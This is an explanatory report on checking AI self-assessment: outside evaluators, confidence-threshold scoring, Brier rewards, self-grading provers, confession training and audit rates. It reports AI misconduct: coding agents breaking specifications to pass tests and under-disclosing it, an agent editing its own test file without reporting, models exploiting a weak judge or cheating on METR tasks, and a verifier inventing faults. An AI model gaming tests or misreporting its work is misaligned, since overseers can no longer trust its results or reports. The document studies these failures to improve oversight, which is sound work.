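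For example, suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. An estimator that can't find the flaw might rate every step 99% likely. If the possible errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so the estimator can reject the conclusion without naming the bad step. But an honest argument of the same form would fail in the same way. The proof that honesty wins therefore assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates are slightly off. An argument with several independent lines of support can meet that condition, but a long chain in which every link is essential may not. The result is also mathematical, and how well trained models would follow the honest strategy is a separate question.

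Most readings of clause 14 need only a few steps, so the manufacturer can largely ignore this problem. It matters more for a long proof or a large change to a program, where the flaw may be in one line among thousands.

### A person as judge

A lawyer doesn't share the assistant's parameters or training, so her mistakes are more likely to differ from the assistant's. People also seem to differ more from one another than models do. Kohli put the human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the test, and the nine models at no more than 2.5. The comparison is probably biased somewhat in people's favor, because the majority view of human annotators also defined the correct answers.

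Human judges cost more than models. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, about four cents an answer, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. People also run short of time and may accept a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

It therefore makes sense for the manufacturer to send the lawyer the readings that two unrelated models disagree on and a random sample of those they agree on. The sample is the only part of her work that could reveal a mistake the models share.

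### Developers who rate their own progress

AI developers also judge their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It disclosed that its own models had made the ratings behind these figures.

The low February figure limits how much the rating can have overstated Claude's role. A rater that wrongly credited Claude with leading 5% of all tasks would have reported about 5% in February, if it used the same standard in both months. But if Claude took part in more of the work by August, there would have been more borderline cases where the rater could overstate its role. A change in the rating model could also have moved the figure.

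An outside evaluator would need a definition of "leading" that someone else could apply, complete records from which to draw a sample of tasks, and the freedom to publish an unwelcome result. The raters should rate old and new tasks together, without knowing which month each came from. A model from another developer could rate most of the tasks, as long as people rated a random share to measure its errors.

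The nearest equivalent so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how fast Anthropic's models are improving rather than who leads the work. Benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

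Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. The public therefore has to rely partly on a qualified outsider's opinion, without a guarantee that it is right. That opinion still has some value, because METR can disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

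### What the pledges of outside evaluators have led to

McCandlish described that assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September. These are outside experts who work within a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic had set a limited precedent in August 2025, when they published the results of their own safety tests on each other's released models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues for going further because tests on a finished model come too late to catch dangerous behaviour during development, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from such work, but the timing of that attack supports its argument.

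Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware and office space but can't access model architecture or customer data. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

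OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's six-person team may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. A critic in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than a judge's,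 because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

Both companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The standard that disqualified Lord Cottenham would also disqualify Accenture from judging Anthropic.

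## Tying self-assessment to outside results

An independent opinion can still be wrong, whether it comes from a lawyer, a second model or an embedded evaluator. The results of a test suite or proof checker depend much less on anyone's opinion of the work. Later events, such as an arbitrator's ruling on clause 14, can also settle a question. Owners can rarely get such a result for every output, so they still rely on the system's own assessment most of the time. But developers and owners can use the results they do get to reward accurate self-assessment and penalise false reports.

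Each kind of result has gaps. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to write, and a proof checker covers only the formal statement. Outcomes arrive late, and the system's own advice can affect which ones the firm sees. If the assistant tells the buyer that the supplier is allowed to raise its prices and she pays, nobody goes to an arbitrator, and the firm never learns whether the answer was right. A record of rulings would therefore consist mostly of cases where the assistant advised the firm to refuse.

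### Producing answers and checking them

Self-assessment can help most when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap, but they use the term for two nearly opposite quantities.

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a model answers each question several times and a checker picks one of the answers. The gap is the share of questions with at least one correct answer minus the share for which the checker picks a correct one. If the model produces at least one correct answer for 80 of 100 questions and the checker picks a correct one for 65, the gap is 15 percentage points. A large gap means the checker often fails to pick a correct answer when the model has produced one.

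Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use the term for cases where checking is ahead. They distinguish three kinds of gap: factual (recognising a name is easier than recalling it), computational (checking a solution can be easier than finding it) and aesthetic (people can admire prose they couldn't write). For facts, they measure producing by the probability of giving the right answer, and checking by

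$$V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept a right answer}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject a wrong answer}) - \max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

Here *α* is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. The last term subtracts the score a checker would get by always giving whichever verdict is more often correct. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. If half the proposed answers are wrong, *V* is 0.775 − 0.5, or 0.275. If one in ten is wrong, *V* is 0.915 − 0.9, or 0.015. The same checker adds less when the proposed answers are more accurate.

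Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, to control what the models had seen, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

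A third experiment is more worrying for self-assessment. The researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training text did not include any statement that the old answer was now false, and real updates seldom include one either. An assistant that had learned a firm's standard terms this way might state the new price cap correctly and still approve a draft that used the old one.

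Commercial models showed part of the same pattern. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were tested on answering questions and checking answers about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could do neither for the most obscure facts. They could check answers about better-documented facts but not produce them, and they could do both for the best-documented facts.

### Scores that make guessing costly

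Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

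$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, a misprint that the published version corrects.) An answer with a 92% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.92 − 0.08 × 3, or 0.68. At 60%, the expected score is 0.60 − 0.40 × 3, or −0.60, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

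Some national exams have used penalties of this kind for years. The proposal is new in telling the model the penalty and adding it to well-known benchmarks, which influence how developers build models. Examiners can then check whether a model makes fewer errors as the threshold rises, without asking it for a confidence score.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

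They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. When the instructions didn't mention scoring and only right answers counted, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's score. When the instructions stated a penalty for wrong answers, it raised every model's score. A developer who wants to do well in the usual rankings therefore has a reason to leave the safeguard out.

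A model may abstain often and still ignore the confidence threshold in its prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models. With a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" increased the rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability that their answer was right.

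An owner can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by showing an answer only if a separately measured confidence score meets it. When Moon adjusted the scores using answers to the same set of questions, this method showed answers to 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 17% at 0.75. But when Moon applied an adjustment from one set of trivia questions to another, the result at 0.75 was worse than never answering. The manufacturer would therefore need settled cases from its own contracts to adjust the scores.

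Training can make a model follow the threshold, although an earlier attempt failed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to how the training method scales rewards. The method samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the spread. Suppose half the answers are wrong and half are abstentions. Wrong answers then get an adjusted reward of −1 and abstentions get +1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. The model therefore gets almost no signal that some errors carry larger penalties than others.

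They removed the division and scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds. This keeps large penalties from dominating training without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a four-billion-parameter model increased its abstention rate from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the threshold, but at 0.9 it still fell short of the 90% accuracy the prompt required.

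### Paying for an accurate confidence score

A threshold produces only a decision to answer or abstain. To get a useful number, a developer can reward the number itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q*, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward for being right:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

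$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's reported confidence, *q*, equals the answer's chance of being right, *p*. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model reports 60%, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. When *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

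A model can avoid the Brier penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence, but it then scores 0, which is less than the expected score of any honest attempt with some chance of success. A logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper scoring rule but has no upper limit, can make this strategy worthwhile. With a 50% chance of being right, an honest attempt would have an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

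Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence to answer, then tested it on those questions and on six other sets.

| Test | Measure | Reward for right answers only | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
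| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Accuracy barely changed on HotpotQA, and the scores began to separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration rewards don't always improve this separation, and the one Wang, Luo and colleagues used didn't improve the AUROC. The remaining error of 0.21 on other subjects is large. Training like this ties the score to outside results only for questions similar to those with an answer key.

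### A prover that grades its own proofs

Many tasks have no short answer that can be checked against an answer key. A mathematical proof can reach the right conclusion by bad reasoning, and most proofs aren't written in a formal language that a program can check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that learned to grade informal proofs, including its own.

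When they asked an earlier version to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They addressed this in three stages:

1. Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier learned to list each proof's faults and predict the grade, earning more the closer it came.
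2. The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right grade while inventing the faults. The developers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade. Adding its assessment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the fault reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier, with no loss of accuracy in the grades.
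3. A prover learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The verifier graded the proof, and a meta-verification score measured the quality of the assessment.

For output in the required format, the prover's reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

Here *s* is the verifier's grade for the proof, *s′* is the grade the prover gives itself, and *m* is the quality of the prover's written assessment. If *m* is 1, the rewards for the extreme cases are as follows.

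| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting that a proof fails is worth more than falsely claiming it works, but a good proof is worth much more than an honest account of a bad one. So the prover does best by looking for faults and fixing them before submitting the proof.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score that year was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians assessed the highest-scoring proofs, so the results don't rest on the model's own grades.

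The training relied less on outside judgement as it went on, and in the last two rounds automatic grades replaced human ones completely. A proof counted as correct if repeated checks found no fault that the meta-verifier confirmed. Shao and colleagues report that these grades agreed well with experts' judgements. Still, if every version of the model overlooks a flaw, the flawed proof would be graded correct and could then be used in training. A developer who uses this method should therefore keep having mathematicians grade a random sample of proofs.

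### Rewarding a separate confession

Sometimes a system has the relevant information but leaves it out of its report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined coding agents that broke a specification in order to pass a test. Nearly all of them recognised in their reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, but how often they told the user varied widely by model. In many partial disclosures, the agents identified the special case in the code with a neutral phrase such as "compatibility value" but did not say that it broke the specification.

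OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for reporting honestly on its own answers. After the main answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a violation doesn't lower that reward.

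In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it reported that the letter had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. If the model had broken its instructions in half the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

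In a further experiment, OpenAI used a weak, easily fooled model to reward both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit this judge in its answers, which scored higher with the weak judge while a stronger judge found them less accurate. But its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests this happened because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that can pass the judge. That is plausible for a miscounted sentence, but may be less true of a subtle legal argument.

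Confessions missed most of these violations because the model was confused or had not detected its mistake. If the contract assistant misread "charges", for example, it would not report the error because it had not detected one. Confessions therefore expose shortcuts better than they expose misunderstandings. OpenAI presents the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

Later work deals with two possible side effects of training a model to confess. The training changes the same parameters that produce the model's answers, which could make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits such as inventing citations and promoting themselves.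 For four of these traits, Llama-3.3-70B confessed to behaviour it had never been trained to show on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. An owner who counts confessions would overestimate the problem with Llama.

### How many reports to check

A confession reward still depends on a model's judgement of the confession. An owner can also check some reports against the facts. Suppose a false report gains *g* if nobody checks it and costs *L* if somebody does, while an honest report gains nothing. If the owner checks a random share *x* of reports, the expected gain from a false one is

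$$(1-x)\,g - xL$$

which is negative when

$$x > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, checking 10% of reports makes lying break even, and checking more makes it a losing strategy. Checking 10% of ten thousand contract readings would take a lawyer about 250 hours, instead of 2,500 for all of them. The same arithmetic applies to abstaining. With a nine-point penalty, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right, just as a lie is worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to escape a check.

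The result assumes that a check always exposes a false report. If a check exposes a false report only 80% of the time, the owner has to check 12.5% of reports. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor examines 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and detects 80% of the faults in those. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three. If lawyers notice a missing cap only one time in twenty, checking every report would still give only a 5% chance of detection, which is too low to deter lying at these stakes.

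It also assumes that an honest report takes no more effort to produce than a false one. But an agent that truthfully reports a complete code review has to read every file. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) includes the difference in effort in its version of the condition, though the printed formula has the sign of that term reversed. If honesty takes *c* more effort, the share to check becomes (*g* + *c*)/(*g* + *L*). With *c* = 0.5, that share rises from 10% to 15%.

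A penalty for false reports has to affect whatever produces them. When a lawyer catches a false report, that doesn't change a deployed model whose parameters are fixed, so the checks can influence its behaviour only if the developer uses the results in training. The checks can deter a vendor more directly, for example if its contract requires it to refund fees for false reports. They also have to be unpredictable, because a system that could recognise the audited cases could report honestly only in those. No penalty deters honest mistakes, but checking a random sample does show how common mistakes are.

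Finally, a larger penalty doesn't replace checking. Raising it from 9 to 99 reduces the share that must be checked from 10% to 1%, but an auditor who finds checking burdensome and expects few lies will check less. In the standard model, a larger penalty therefore lowers the rate of checking but doesn't change the rate of violations, which depends only on what the auditor gains and loses by checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this "paradox of penalties" to AI oversight. It also cites laboratory experiments in which people responded to penalties more than the model predicts, so penalties can still help.

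An owner can avoid the paradox by committing to a rate of checks in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies such commitments, where the chance of an audit can depend on what the agent reports. The manufacturer could check a larger share of the readings where an error would cost it the most, as long as it also checked some of the others.

### When the outside check is wrong

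All these designs assume that the outside result is right. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, grades each solution by running tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit concentrated on suspicious cases, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, which could give them an unfair advantage.

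Flawed tests distort self-assessment as well as rankings. Suppose a test wrongly rejects one correct solution in ten, and a model has an 80% chance of solving a problem. Its solution has only a 72% chance of passing, so with a threshold of 75%, the model should abstain from a problem it can probably solve. A Brier penalty has the same effect because it rewards a model for predicting the test result. A model trained on flawed tests therefore learns to report its chance of passing them instead of its chance of being right.

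Systems can also change or exploit the test. In one episode in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a test expected a program to count three words in "hello world". The agent, Qwen3.7-Plus, edited the test file, reasoning that a human auditor would understand the fix was necessary. It never submitted a report. The agent was right about the test, but if an agent can edit its own tests, a pass is no longer evidence that its code works, even when a particular edit is justified. The agent would have done better to report the faulty test and leave the file alone.

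Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Publishing both figures at least lets readers see how much the estimate depends on that scoring decision.

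An owner can keep the tests where the system can't read or edit them, and have people examine a sample of both passes and failures. The manufacturer's settled contract questions need the same care. If the lawyer who prepared the answer key overlooked the cap in clause 22, an assistant that correctly identified it would lose three points.
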